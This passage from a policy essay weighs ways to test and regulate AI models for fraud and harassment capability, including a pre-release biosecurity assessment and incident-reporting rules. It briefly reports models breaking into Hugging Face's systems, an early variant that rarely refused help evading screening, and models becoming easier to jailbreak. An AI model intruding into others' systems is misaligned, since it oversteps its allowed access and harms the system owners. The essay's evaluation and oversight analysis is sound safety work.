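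Time to closure is the measure to collect first, because it needs no new environment or outside cooperation and it determines how much the laboratory tests are worth. If the slow cases take months, a developer would have good reason to build the closed environment next, starting by measuring targets per operator, which applies to both fraud and harassment.

### Three regimes

A legislator or developer could use these measures in several ways. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and each could be several times higher or lower without changing how the regime works.

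| | Inside the framework | In a lower tier | Outside, with mandatory incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Each successful deception costs a tenth of what it costs a human gang | One operator can handle 1,000 targets, or harass 100 people for three weeks | The developer finds an operation that contacted 10,000 people or harassed 100 |
| Who acts | Senior safety staff, who hold the model back until safeguards are good enough | The body that approves releases, which requires working scam detection at launch | The developer, which reports within 15 days, and then a regulator |
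| Evaluation effort per model | Several weeks, with outside experts | A few days, once the test exists | Almost none before release, but steady work for investigators |

Biology gives some idea of how much time and work the first regime would require. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment by the biosecurity group, which had tested earlier OpenAI models. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The assessment took one outside team 18 days, with benchmarks it could reuse. A fraud assessment of the same depth would need a similar slot in every release schedule, and someone would first have to build the benchmarks.

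In return, the first regime gives the strongest protection against a sudden jump in ability. But its trigger depends on the success rate with real victims, the number testers know least about. Senior staff deciding whether to hold back a product worth billions would probably find reasons to doubt a figure that might be wrong by a factor of five.

The lower tier doesn't need that number. It uses targets per operator, which is measured directly in the closed environment. An error would do little damage because the action it triggers is inexpensive. At worst, a company builds scam detection for a model that scammers don't use. A company could, however, set up poor detection and claim to have fulfilled the duty. Planted operations would reveal this, so the duty should include publishing the share of them caught.

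Incident reporting places the least burden on developers before release, and it would produce information that nobody has now. The trigger has to be the number of people contacted rather than the amount of money lost, because developers rarely know how much was lost. This rule would have required a report on the dating network, even though no one knows how much its users spent. Legislators would have to create a new reporting duty, since California's covers only incidents that meet its definition of catastrophe, which sets a much higher threshold.

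This regime gives companies a reason not to look hard for scams, because those that do will have more to report, and journalists will count the reports. A regulator could soften this by also asking every company for its results on planted operations, so that a long list of incidents looks like good work when the detection rate is high. Reporting also doesn't work for open-weight models that a gang runs on its own machines, though companies that rent out such models could be required to report.

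For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, combining the lower tier with incident reports seems to give the most benefit for the effort. The lower tier's laboratory test can warn of an ability before anyone abuses it, and the reports show whether the test measured the right things. The case for the full framework is much stronger when a company is about to publish a model's weights.

### Tests that change nothing

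Sceptics will object that developers already run many tests and release the models anyway. Opus 5.5, for example, went on sale despite its worse results. Even for biology, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher number would have triggered its next threshold. He describes the borderline decisions as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. If staff can explain away a biology score, they will do so more readily with a fraud score.

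But a test result can lead a developer to change a model even if it crosses no threshold. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade screening. A week after the preliminary findings, OpenAI had updated versions ready, and it supplied one that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so the change repaired a second layer of defence and prevented no immediate danger. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak.

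Both repairs concerned high-risk requests, and the SecureBio one fell in a category where OpenAI has binding commitments. A product team might not interrupt a launch for a fraud result that arrived eleven days before it. Companies can address this by deciding on the response before anyone sees the score and choosing responses milder than a delay. They could adopt two such rules without classifying fraud as catastrophic. If a model does worse than its predecessor on fraud or harassment, the company would have to fix the regression within 30 days or publish its reasons for leaving it. If the model crosses the lower-tier trigger, scam detection would have to be running on the first day.

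Companies can write rules like this quickly when they want to. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. But developers may well wait for an equally serious fraud case before they do the same for fraud.

Banks can use a published result as a forecast even if the developer does nothing about it. This requires the test to stay the same from one model to the next, which is a good reason not to rebuild it around each model's latest weaknesses.

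A developer should also drop a fraud test if running it on every new model for a year leads to no fix, no change in monitoring and no warning that a bank acted on. It should then reassign the staff to the investigators who close scam accounts.
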